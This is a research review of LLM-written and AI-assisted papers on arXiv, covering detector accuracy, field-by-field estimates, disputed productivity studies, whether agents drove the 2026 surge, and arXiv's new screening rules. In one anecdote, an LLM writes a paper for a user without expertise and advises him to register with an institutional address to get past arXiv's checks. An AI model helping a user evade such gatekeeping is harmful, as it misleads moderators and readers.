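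An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. Developers usually train it on pairs of human and LLM passages. It scores each text and flags those whose score passes a threshold. It sometimes flags human texts (false positives) and misses LLM texts. The formula for word counts also corrects for these errors. In this case, h is the share of human texts that the detector flags, a is the share of LLM texts that it catches, and f is the share of all papers that it flags.

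False positives matter most where few people use LLMs. If a detector flags 2 per cent of human-written papers, it will report that 2 per cent of papers are AI-written in a field that has none. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested two methods on computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022. An estimator based on adjectives put the LLM share at 1.9 per cent for ordinary papers and 13.1 per cent for reviews, so they corrected its later results. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged none of the papers.

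Pangram's false positives are still rare. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that it labelled 4,999 of 5,000 human abstracts as fully human. But the share of LLM-rewritten abstracts it missed varied strongly between model versions, and also between disciplines. An estimate of AI use can therefore fall simply because authors have switched to a newer model.

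Detectors may recognise old papers from their training data and so flag fewer papers from before ChatGPT than they otherwise would. If so, flags should jump suddenly at the date where the training data end. *The rising tide pt1* (2026) ran Pangram on quantum-physics abstracts month by month and found a gradual rise with no such jump.

### The newest estimates by field

The broadest recent survey of arXiv is by unslop (2026), which makes a free AI-text detector. It scored the full text of 12,750 papers, including 2,000 from 2021 and 2022 as a control. The rest were from January 2023 to July 2026, about 25 a month from each of ten fields. The survey used the first version of each paper, since later revisions could have added LLM text, and set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.4 per cent of the control papers. The flagged share reached nearly 39 per cent in early 2026 and was about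 32 per cent in the latest full quarter.

In unslop's own tests, the detector caught 85 per cent of AI academic text. If it did as well on real papers, the formula would raise the figure from 32 per cent to 37. The survey also sampled equal numbers of papers from each field, while papers with a computer-science category made up about half of arXiv's total in September 2026. If the detector flagged 65 per cent of those, the flagged computer-science papers alone would make up about a third of all arXiv papers.

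The table below gives unslop's results for the year to July 2026, based on about 300 papers per field. The last column adds Elazar and Antoniak's Pangram result for computer science (excluding reviews), Saad and Ting's for astronomy, and results from two other papers. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) runs Pangram on economics papers, and *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) builds detectors for mathematical writing.

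| Field | Flagged by unslop | 95% interval | Another estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 65.0% | 59–70% | 23% of abstracts, 2025 |
| Quantitative biology | 56.3% | 51–62% | |
| Electrical engineering | 51.3% | 46–57% | |
| Economics and finance | 47.0% | 41–53% | Almost 50% with a flagged passage |
| Applied physics | 34.0% | 29–40% | |
| Statistics | 31.3% | 26–37% | |
| Condensed matter | 24.0% | 19–29% | |
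| High-energy physics | 14.0% | 10–18% | |
| Astrophysics | 10.7% | 7–14% | 54% of papers, 2025 |
| Mathematics | 0.7% | 0–2% | 23% of prose passages, August 2026 |

Part of the gap in computer science comes from reading abstracts instead of full papers. In unslop's results, the same paper has scored under 20 per cent on its abstract and over 70 per cent on its body. The dates of the estimates also differ. Both astronomy figures could be right, because a light AI edit may leave a few telltale words that Saad and Ting's method detects across many papers, without making any single paper read as machine-written.

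The fall from 39 to 32 per cent in 2026 is unlikely to mean that authors were giving up LLMs, since newer models that are harder to detect would produce the same fall. *MELD* (2026), which used a different detector, found a similar fall in cs.AI, from 47 per cent of texts in January to 30 per cent in June.

### Mathematics and the blind spot

unslop warns that its figure for mathematics is hard to interpret. Its detector learned from ordinary scientific English, and little of that remains once the equations are gone. Huang and colleagues showed how serious this problem can be. They removed passages from papers written before ChatGPT and asked 15 LLMs to fill the gaps, using the rest of the paper as context. From text extracted from PDFs, the latest version of Pangram caught 69 per cent of the prose by the five strongest models but only 32 per cent of their proofs.

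Their own detector, which reads the TeX source, caught about 95 per cent of both. It responds to style rather than mistakes, since it caught correct LLM proofs almost as often as incorrect ones. They then ran it on one random proof and one random passage of prose from each paper in a large arXiv sample. By August 2026 it flagged 23.1 per cent of the prose and 17.6 per cent of the proofs in mathematics, up from almost nothing before 2023. It had flagged fewer than one in 10,000 passages from before ChatGPT, so false positives cannot explain the rise.

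Huang and colleagues sampled only one passage of prose per paper, so the share of mathematics papers with some LLM prose is probably higher than 23 per cent. But a flagged proof shows only that an LLM worded it, and the mathematician may have supplied the argument.

Drawing that distinction means relying on what authors disclose. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), a data note from the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. In August, 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The rise could reflect more use, more openness or both. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found that disclosures of substantial use also varied by category, at about 2 per cent of papers in numerical analysis and 5 per cent in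 the small "general mathematics" category.

Mathematicians seem far more open about AI than astronomers. Only 0.81 per cent of astronomy papers from 2025 disclosed any use of AI, and about 66 showed a trace of it for every one that disclosed it. In almost all of these disclosures, authors mentioned only grammar, clarity or other language editing. In telescoper's experience as an editor, authors who disclose AI use understate it.

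A second test by Huang and colleagues supports that suspicion. They trained a detector to distinguish human, polished and generated text and ran it on recent arXiv papers. It labelled at most 1.1 per cent of passages as polished in any month, while the share it labelled as generated reached 31.1 per cent. They infer that authors commonly use LLMs for more than polishing. That is plausible, but all their polished training examples came from a single prompt asking for better fluency and clarity. Real editing takes many more forms, and the detector may label some of it as generated. It also mistook 19 per cent of polished prose and 44 per cent of polished proofs for human writing.

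### Do authors who use LLMs write more?

A field can adopt LLMs without producing more papers. Goldsmith-Pinkham earlier found little evidence of an AI-driven boom in economics papers, and quantitative biology, second in unslop's table, shrank in 2026. Finding out whether LLM users write more requires following individual authors.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, was one of the co-authors. About 1.2 million of the preprints came from arXiv, and the rest from bioRxiv, an archive for biology, and SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. They left out the core AI fields, where output was growing fast for other reasons.

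Their detector compared the words in each abstract with those in human abstracts from before 2023 and in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They dated each author's adoption of LLMs from the author's first flagged abstract, and compared output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

After authors adopted LLMs, their output was 36.2 per cent higher on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN. The often-quoted range of 24 to 89 per cent covers different groups of authors across all three sites. The lowest figure is for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, and the highest is for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. For the same Asian group on arXiv, the increase was 43 per cent. This fits the idea that LLMs help most when writing in English is slow and difficult, though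 the researchers guessed authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions.

Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at whether complex prose still indicates good research. They scored the complexity of abstracts by sentence and word length, and checked which preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted.

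Publication by that date is a rough measure of quality, since some preprints had been public for only a few months. But the team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. An editor who takes sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work would therefore misjudge the papers that LLMs helped to write.

### A gain without a cause

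Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that the way the study dated adoption can create a gain by itself. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper has a 15 per cent chance of being flagged, an author with four papers in a month has a 48 per cent chance of at least one flag, compared with 15 per cent for an author with one. "Adoption", as marked by a flag, therefore tends to fall in a busy month.

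The more lasting distortion comes from using the month before an author's first flagged paper as the baseline. An author might post one paper a month on average, at random times, and never change her habits. If 15 per cent of her papers are flagged on average, the month before her first flag averages 0.85 papers, because it can contain only unflagged ones. Later months can contain both kinds and average 1. Compared with the month before adoption, she seems to have become 18 per cent more productive.

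Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output never changed. When they dated each author's adoption of LLMs by the first flagged paper, they found a statistically significant gain in output 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent when they used random dates. They then rebuilt the arXiv analysis, replacing the detector's flags with ones that could not indicate LLM use. The table converts their average coefficients, which are logarithms, into percentages.

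| What marked "adoption" | Apparent gain in output |
|---|---|
| LLM detector, as in the original study | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| Random flags | 35% |
| LLM detector, applied before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

Renault and colleagues argue that the original method would show a gain in output whether or not LLMs caused one, so its result is poor evidence of an effect. They do not conclude that LLMs have no effect.

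### The reply

In August 2026, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues accepted in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the distortion is real but argued that it is too small to explain their result. Its size depends on how often the detector flags papers, and some of the placebo flags had been far more frequent than the real ones. When they flagged papers at random at the detector's rate of 14.7 per cent, the gain measured with the real detector was about 13 per cent higher than with the random flags. With a stricter detector, which flagged 5.4 per cent of papers, the difference was 20 per cent.

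They also tried methods that the distortion cannot affect. In the simplest, they identified adopters by their flags in 2023 and compared the adopters' output in the first half of 2024 with that in the first half of 2022. Neither period contains the month of adoption or the month before it. Output rose by 17 per cent, or 25 per cent with the stricter detector, while the same test on data from before ChatGPT found no rise. This comparison has no control group, so the measured rise includes the effect of anything else that raised output between 2022 and 2024.

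Another test compared new adopters with everyone not yet flagged, including people who would adopt LLMs later. The same distortion affects both groups and cancels out. The gain was only 7 per cent, which is probably too low because some of the comparison group went on to use LLMs and may have become more productive too.

The reply makes a convincing case that LLM users' output rose, but by roughly 7 to 25 per cent rather than the original estimate of 36. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that LLMs caused the rise. A researcher with a backlog of results to write up has a good reason to start using an LLM, and would have posted more papers anyway. The data also stop in June 2024, more than a year before Denario's release, so they cover authors who had help from chatbots, not from paper-writing agents.

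## Did AI agents cause the surge?

AI tools very probably caused much of the rise outside computer science. It is unclear how much of it came from agents rather than better chatbots, and there is little evidence that fully automatic papers make up a large part of it.

Contaldi makes the most detailed case for agents. His argument has four premises:

1. Submissions began to grow faster between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work for long periods on their own.
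2. Earlier chatbots set off no such change outside computer science.
3. The rise is largest in fields where people can do all their research at a desk.
4. Theoretical particle physics sped up, while experimental particle physics did not.

He concludes that the new tools could carry a research problem through to the end, while the older ones mostly helped write up the research. He infers this from the overall pattern and does not identify any paper as an agent's work. He acknowledges that an unrelated change affecting formal fields from early 2026 would produce the same pattern, though he knows of no such change.

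### The timing

Contaldi puts the delay at two to four months after the releases of late 2025, among them Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November. That is a plausible time for researchers to try a new tool and finish a paper with it. But growth did not change everywhere at once. Contaldi also searched each field for the single date at which its growth rate changed most clearly:

| Field | Best date | Plausible range |
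|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | September 2024 | July–December 2024 |
| Economics and finance | December 2024 | August 2024–February 2025 |
| Statistics | May 2025 | December 2024–August 2025 |
| Quantum physics | September 2025 | August–November 2025 |
| Condensed matter | November 2025 | September 2025–February 2026 |
| Theoretical particle physics | December 2025 | November 2025–January 2026 |
| Mathematics | March 2026 | March–April 2026 |

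Statistics has almost as large an excess over trend as mathematics, but the estimated date when its growth sped up falls before the late-2025 releases. This doesn't rule out agents as a cause, because a search for a single date will pick one somewhere in the middle if growth sped up twice or gradually. Submissions in statistics grew by 15 per cent in 2025 and 38 per cent in 2026, which would fit a small change followed by a big one. Still, something had begun to raise submissions in several fields before the new agents arrived.

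Mathematics has the opposite problem, since its growth took off only in the spring and was still accelerating in September. One batch of releases would explain that only if researchers took most of a year to adopt the tools or the tools kept improving. Both probably happened, but submission counts can't show how much each contributed.

### What chatbots did before

Outside computer science, submissions grew by 8.1 per cent a year from January 2022 to November 2025. Contaldi considers this normal, since arXiv as a whole had long grown by about 9 per cent. But the 9 per cent includes computer science, which was probably already growing faster than the rest, and his counts for separate fields begin only in 2022. If the other fields had been growing by, say, 5 per cent before then, their growth sped up while chatbots were spreading.

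A modest effect would also be hard to see. Kusumegi and colleagues later estimated that LLM users' output rose by 7 to 25 per cent. If a fifth of authors wrote 17 per cent more, total submissions would rise by 3.4 per cent, which is less than the usual monthly variation. So chatbots may well have raised output before 2026, but by far less than the 2026 surge. In Nee and colleagues' counts, mathematics submissions grew by 5.5 per cent in 2023, 9.0 per cent in 2024 and 7.1 per cent in 2025, then by 33.5 per cent in the first eight months of 2026.

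### Desks and laboratories

Submissions are furthest above trend in mathematics and statistics, slightly above it in astrophysics and below it in quantitative biology. Tools that can reason and write but cannot make physical observations would produce roughly this pattern.

Computer science submissions exceeded their trend by only 5.5 per cent, even though the field needs no laboratory and agents are good at writing code. The field's own boom had already made its trend line steep, which also makes it a poor comparison group. Contaldi subtracts this 5.5 per cent from the 17.1 per cent excess for all other papers, which leaves an extra 11.6 percentage points outside computer science. Since computer scientists use agents too, this difference could be small even if agents had a large effect in every field.

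Within mathematics, disclosed AI help is only loosely linked to growth in submissions. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui used an LLM to search 32,944 mathematics papers from March to August 2026 for statements about AI use. They called the use substantive if AI helped with the mathematics itself, for example by constructing a proof. Numerical analysis and optimisation, where submissions grew least, had low rates of substantive use, at 1.9 and 2.9 per cent. Combinatorics had a rate of 11.7 per cent, and Nee and colleagues found that its submissions grew by 57 per cent between January and August, the most of any large subfield. But differential geometry, where submissions nearly tripled by September, had a rate of only 3.9 per cent.

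Particle physics gives the argument only weak support, because it offers a single pair of fields, theory and experiment, with almost the same growth over two years. The two seem easier to compare because they share conferences, funding and publishing habits. In 2026 growth sped up in theory and slowed down in experiment, but over 2025 and 2026 together theory grew by 27 per cent and experiment by 26. Experiment's unusually strong 2025 could be chance, since the field produces only about 200 papers a month.

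### Who uses coding agents?

If agents caused the surge, the fields that use them most should have grown most. The figures that Contaldi cites suggest the reverse. In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Yang (2026) found that use of Anthropic's coding agent was highest among economists and social scientists, at up to 3.4 per cent, and lowest among mathematicians and environmental scientists, at about 1.4 per cent.

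Yang used GitHub records and did not question anyone, though Contaldi calls this a survey. Through ORCID, a register that gives researchers a permanent identifier, he found 15,933 scientists with recent peer-reviewed papers and a linked, active GitHub account. By default, Claude Code lists itself as a co-author when it saves changes to a program. Yang found this mark for 331 of the scientists, or 2.1 per cent, by February 2026.

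The method misses anyone who uses another company's agent, keeps their code private or turns off the mark. It also misses mathematicians who get a proof from an AI model without writing a program. With 331 users spread over many fields, the gap between 1.4 and 3.4 per cent may be due to a few dozen people.

Contaldi replies that what matters is how well the tools do a field's core task, not how many people use one product. An AI that proves theorems does a central part of a mathematician's job, but an economist whose AI writes data-analysis code still needs a question and suitable data. The economist Arin Dube (2026) made a similar point in a thread on X in March, arguing that LLMs can replace good research assistants but not good ideas, and that a shortage of assistants never held economics back. Mathematics also has many unanswered questions. Papers with substantive AI use in Jin, Ke and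 Sui's sample dealt with 717 named open problems, and their authors described 510 of them as fully solved.

I find no independent test of this reply, though.

Contaldi does not measure how well the tools do each field's core task, so he could fit the explanation to almost any ranking of fields after the fact. Nee and colleagues expect a jump in capability to show up most in work that is easy to check, such as coding and enumerative search. That fits combinatorics but not numerical analysis, where growth was low even though running a program is often a good check.

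Asking researchers directly gives much higher figures. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March, in which 20 per cent of respondents used a coding agent more than once a week. Among economists, the share was 39 per cent. Anthropic, which sells such an agent, recruited the respondents for a study that offered free access to it, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

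The gap between the two measures greatly affects how plausible it is that agents caused the surge. If agents caused the whole 17 per cent excess outside computer science and only 2.1 per cent of authors used them, each user would have had to write about eight extra papers for every one they would normally have written, which is hard to believe. In economics, where the excess is also 17 per cent, it is plausible that agents caused all of it if 39 per cent of authors used them, because each user would have had to write only 44 per cent more papers than normal.

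Agent users in the survey had posted about 75 per cent more working papers (the economists' term for preprints) over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had not submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic warns that early adopters may have been more productive to begin with.

Use of AI agents also grew quickly during 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Most of its authors work at OpenAI. The number of weekly users rose more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. The share of individual users who gave Codex a task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. But fewer than 1 per cent of people with personal accounts for ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with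 17.3 per cent of those with accounts through an organisation. The timing fits Contaldi's argument, but the records do not show how many Codex users were academics.

### The missing boom in economics

Economists' heavy use of agents makes their output a useful test. In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham compared yearly growth in 2022–2024 with growth in 2024–2026:

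| Source | 2022–2024 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% |
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% |
| National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) | 5% | 9% |

On SSRN, the main archive for economics, the total number of papers had been growing by about 5 per cent a year, and recently by about 10. He considers this his least reliable source because he had to piece the figures together from a few archived web pages. Submissions to the American Economic Association's journals have also risen, but partly because they are recovering from an earlier fall. The association's leading journal received fewer submissions in 2025 than in 2018.

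These results conflict less with the arXiv-wide studies than they seem to, because averaging over two years hides a late change. If submissions grew by 14 per cent a year for 18 months and by 34 per cent a year for the next six, the average would be just under 19 per cent, which is the table's figure for economics. Contaldi, who compares the same months of successive years and whose data run to September 2026, found growth of 34 per cent in economics and finance in 2026. But growth in those fields had already reached 22.5 per cent in 2025, before the agents he has in mind appeared.

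The sources also cover different people. Only the NBER's own affiliates can post there, so its series leaves out newcomers. Journals charge for submission, which discourages people from sending papers that took little effort to write. arXiv received only 418 papers in economics and finance in September 2026, about 1 per cent of its total, so economics submissions could have grown quickly or not at all with little effect on the overall surge.

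The machine learning figures are harder to explain if agents caused the surge. Goldsmith-Pinkham expected the biggest jump there but found none. In Contaldi's later data, growth rose from 20 to 25 per cent, which is still a small change for a field where many people know how to use agents.

### Other causes

| Possible cause | What it would predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Boom in AI research | AI categories speed up most | Mathematics sped up most, and cs.AI hardly at all |
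| More researchers | Gradual growth over years | A sharp change within months |
| Pressure to publish | Gradual growth in most fields | A sharp change, very uneven between fields |
| New or expected rules | A rush before the deadline, then a fall | Growth continued for months |
| New research topics | Growth in a few subfields | Growth in 29 of 30 mathematics subfields |

The boom in AI research accounts for many of the extra computer-science papers, but it does not explain the rise in papers on subjects such as differential geometry. An increase in the number of researchers is also an unlikely explanation, because universities cannot train thousands of mathematicians between February and September.

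Pressure to publish could have combined with AI agents to cause the surge. Researchers had reasons to want more publications long before 2026, and agents that shorten the work make it easier to publish more. If agents caused the surge, the way universities hire and promote would also be a partial cause, because it rewards publishing.

arXiv changed its rules twice during this period. The endorsement requirement of January 2026 should have reduced submissions from newcomers. The limit of two papers a month could have caused a rush in September if submitters had expected it, but Boboris announced it the day it took effect, and mathematics submissions had been rising since the spring.

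New topics deserve more attention than the table gives them. When an AI solves a well-known problem, mathematicians may write papers that simplify or extend the proof. AI would have caused those papers even if people wrote every word. Combinatorics, which had the most papers with substantive AI use, accounted for 17.7 per cent of the extra mathematics papers from January to August.

### Three different claims

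People who say that AI caused the surge may mean that AI tools helped researchers produce more papers, that agents did much of the work on those papers, or that much of the increase consists of papers produced cheaply and entirely by AI.

There is good evidence that AI tools raised output. Boboris says they are "helping drive these increases", and none of the rival causes explains a sudden change across so many fields. The disclosures in mathematics provide more direct support. Dividing Jin, Ke and Sui's counts by the number of weekdays gives:

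| Mathematics papers per weekday | March 2026 | July 2026 | 1–20 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use disclosed | 228 | 239 | 243 |
| Only editing, coding or similar help | 8 | 21 | 32 |
| Substantive help from AI | 3 | 20 | 45 |
| All papers (before rounding) | 239 | 281 | 320 |

Papers that disclosed AI use account for about 80 per cent of the increase since March. The total rose by a third in five months, while the top row rose by only 7 per cent. Some mathematicians surely started using AI on papers they would have written anyway, or became more open about using it, so not all the papers in the lower rows are extra. But those changes alone would have moved papers from the top row to the others without raising the total.

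The size of the effect is less certain. If AI tools caused all of the increase above the 2022–2025 trend, they account for about 11 per cent of arXiv's papers from December 2025 to September 2026 and 21 per cent of those in mathematics.

It is plausible that agents caused much of the surge, but the evidence is weak. The same models power agents and chatbots, so a model's release date doesn't show which of the two people used. The move towards single-author papers doesn't settle the question either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that, across science more broadly, the long decline of single-author papers stopped or reversed in 23 of 26 fields around 2022, well before the current agents. The review also notes that none of the studies of output it covers measured autonomous agents.

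Physicists' accounts suggest that they supervise AI closely. In the comments on *HEP-TH and AI*, Emil Martinec wrote that Claude was tremendously useful for numerical work he had avoided, but that it had no physical intuition and needed "a firm guiding hand". Chethan Krishnan used AI to write first drafts of sections and to learn unfamiliar subjects. Woit saw few papers in theoretical particle physics that openly relied on AI-generated results.

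Cheap, fully automatic papers are the proposed main cause with the least evidence. Denario and its successors show that people can make such papers, but nobody has counted how many reach arXiv. In mathematics, most of the extra papers come from authors who post fewer than three a month, which is evidence against a few accounts mass-producing them. Thousands of people could still each be uploading one paper that an agent wrote.

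An experiment would best test whether AI increases researchers' output, and Anthropic is running one that gives randomly chosen social scientists access to Claude Code. Comparing universities that buy site licences at different times would provide rougher evidence. To measure the role of agents, arXiv could ask every submitter at upload which tasks an AI did and how much a person checked. Voluntary statements are too patchy for this. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 papers in which only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, about one in 40 of the papers suspected of using them.

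arXiv already has some of the records needed to detect automatically written papers. It knows which account submitted each paper, including rejected ones, and could publish anonymous counts of each account's submissions and rejections. A jump in the number of accounts submitting many papers on unrelated subjects would suggest mass production. But identifying a single automatically written paper from an ordinary account would require the author's code and AI logs, which arXiv does not collect.

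## How does arXiv screen out poor AI-written papers?

arXiv rarely knows how an author produced a paper, so it has to judge by what its moderators can see. Between October 2025 and May 2026 it tightened its rules three times. It stopped taking computer-science reviews that had not passed peer review, made more newcomers find someone to vouch for them, and announced a one-year ban for authors who post LLM output without checking it. These rules work best against careless authors. A paper that is fluent, correctly referenced and empty can still get through.

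### Reviews and position papers

On 31 October 2025, Boboris announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that arXiv's computer-science section would consider review papers (also called surveys, which summarise existing research) and position papers (which argue for an opinion) only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors now have to send proof of acceptance, or arXiv will probably reject the paper. According to The Decoder, ordinary research papers don't need this proof, even if they are about the social effects of technology.

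arXiv told 404 Media and other outlets that it was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". A review needs no new result, which makes it one of the easiest papers for an LLM to write. Moderators don't have time to judge whether a summary is any good, so arXiv left that to other people's reviewers. It said that its other sections might do the same if they had the same problem.

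Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, objected that the rule disadvantages junior and less connected authors. That is plausible, since students often find it harder than well-known researchers to circulate an essay without arXiv's help. But the old practice also favoured well-known people. Moderators made exceptions for reviews and position papers that were of scholarly interest and came from researchers they knew, although arXiv had never officially accepted either type of paper. arXiv therefore described the change as enforcement of an existing rule.

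Avasthi objected on principle. She thinks even the strongest supporters of open science are accidentally building journals by adding filters whenever AI makes them nervous. In practice, some authors lose little. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, offered to host reviews and position papers by Stanford authors and give them a permanent identifier. Authors elsewhere may not have that option, and fewer people browse a university repository than arXiv.

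### Are reviews more often AI-written?

arXiv gave no figures to support its claim about reviews, so Elazar and Antoniak collected some. They drew up to 500 papers a month from each of four fields between 2020 and 2025, for a total of 124,461. An LLM sorted these into reviews (including position papers) and other papers by title and abstract. On papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, it scored 92 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed reviews and false alarms.

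They then estimated how many abstracts in each group an LLM had written. They applied Alpha, the adjective-based estimator, to the whole collection. To save money, they ran Pangram on only 100 papers per field per month. The results for computer science were:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, by Alpha | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Other papers, by Alpha | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Reviews, by Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
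| Other papers, by Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

So arXiv was right that reviews are more often LLM-written than other papers. But testing only abstracts overstates how many papers are LLM-written. When the researchers ran Pangram on the full text of 430 computer-science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58 per cent of them. Based on full text, about 26 per cent of reviews and 16 per cent of other papers in 2025 were LLM-written.

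Most LLM-written papers are not reviews, because ordinary papers far outnumber reviews. Elazar and Antoniak used Pangram's results for abstracts to estimate that computer science had 4,783 LLM-written reviews and 26,801 other LLM-written papers in 2025. If the new rule had kept out all of those reviews, 85 per cent of the LLM-written papers would still have remained. Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

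Their conclusion is too strong. They could count only posted papers, because arXiv did not give them data on rejected ones. If moderators were already rejecting many poor reviews, reviews took up more of their time than a count of posted papers would show. arXiv was also complaining about reviews that add nothing, which is a different problem from abstracts written by an LLM. Still, reviews made up only 8 or 9 per cent of the computer-science papers posted in 2025. The field grew by a third in 2026, so growth in other papers soon outweighed any saving of that size.

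The rule affects some fields much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49 per cent of the computers and society category but only 2 per cent of computer vision. By topic, the share was 60 per cent in safety research and 34 per cent in education. Elazar and Antoniak warn that arXiv could lose half of its papers on computers and society. That is an upper limit, because authors can still post a review once a journal or conference accepts it. But a position paper about a current policy debate may be of little use by then.

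Nobody has properly tested Casper's objection. Elazar and Antoniak looked up the authors' publication records and institutions in a public database, but nine of the 20 author profiles they checked contained errors. Most of the nine had merged several people with the same name, so the researchers put little weight on the results.

### Finding someone to vouch for you

Before 2026, an institutional e-mail address was usually enough for a first submission. But former students and hospital staff often have one, so an address is weak evidence that someone does research. Ginsparg told Singh that he saw this weakness when his son asked an LLM how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the LLM wrote a paper with figures and references and explained how to send it to arXiv. When his son asked whether a lack of expertise would be a problem, the LLM advised him to register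 with an institutional address.

Since 21 January 2026, an institutional email address has no longer been enough for automatic endorsement on arXiv. In mathematics, according to arXiv's page *Math Endorsement*, an author may be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional email address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author posted. Anyone else needs a personal endorsement from an established author.

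A doctoral student whose supervisor has already posted their joint paper can therefore claim that paper and submit her next one herself. A student at the same university with no earlier paper has to ask someone for an endorsement. A mathematician who has left academia may also have to ask, because claimed papers don't count towards automatic endorsement without an institutional email address. People who have already posted in a section can keep posting there.

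Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam who chaired arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that fraudulent submissions were rising and that AI had generated a large fraction of them. He said the rule was mainly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from starting out by sending rubbish to arXiv. The rule has much less effect on experienced authors, who wrote a large share of the extra mathematics papers in 2026.

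The new system also moves some of the screening from arXiv's moderators to its authors. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist, says generative AI has added to the many endorsement requests he receives. He now checks three things about each applicant, starting with whether they have a verified LinkedIn profile. These checks may keep out impostors, but genuine newcomers must satisfy a stranger's personal rules as well as arXiv's.

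In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher similarly argued that the endorsement requirement unfairly disadvantages some groups. The researcher suggested that arXiv hold papers from authors without an endorsement as provisional submissions and have its own staff review them. According to the letter, arXiv did not respond to the substance of the proposal, and when the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, it replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives only one side of the exchange, but getting an endorsement is hard for people who know nobody in their field. Internal review would help them, but it would add to the staff workload that the endorsement rule was supposed to reduce.

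### A one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer-science section, announced a penalty for authors who don't check what an LLM has written for them. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that Dietterich announced it in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. Even before the announcement, arXiv held every author responsible for the whole of a paper.

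The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the output. Dietterich's examples, which 404 Media reproduced, were invented references and leftover remarks from the LLM. One remark was an offer to change a 200-word summary, and another was an instruction to replace the made-up numbers in a table with real ones from the experiments. Dietterich argued that if authors miss things like these, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

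A moderator documents the evidence, and the section chair must then confirm it. Authors can appeal before the ban becomes final, according to Alfonso Maruccia of TechSpot. The ban lasts a year. After that, Dietterich said, arXiv will post an author's paper only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it.

Critics pointed out that this condition had no end date. A preprint server is of little use to someone who can post only papers that have already passed peer review, so the one-year ban looked like a lifetime one. Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, called the penalty "way too strict" for a single piece of sloppiness. Futurism's *Check Your Work* quotes another objection, that a co-author may be unable to check a reference because it is in a language he can't read or a specialty he doesn't know.

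Sigurðsson described a milder version of the penalty to CERN Courier (2026) in July. After the year, authors can ask arXiv to reinstate them. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv may ask for peer-reviewed work first, but it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. This mostly answers the objection that the penalty is a lifetime ban, though three peer-reviewed papers can still take a young researcher years.

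He was less accommodating about co-authors. arXiv typically holds all of them responsible if they agreed to be on the paper. Adding people without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to their institutions. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper without clearance, arXiv will not suspend everyone. It will leave the main punishment to the collaboration, but may also suspend that member.

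### Can arXiv enforce it?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could apply the ban widely in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). He cited a study by Zhenyue Zhao, Ginsparg and others, which found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. The study estimated that thousands of manuscripts containing them will appear on arXiv every year. If there were 3,000 a year, arXiv would have to decide about 12 cases every weekday, each requiring a moderator, a section chair and perhaps an appeal.

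arXiv could save work by pursuing only some of them. But if authors know that they will probably escape punishment even when someone notices, Richardson argued, they have little reason to start checking their references.

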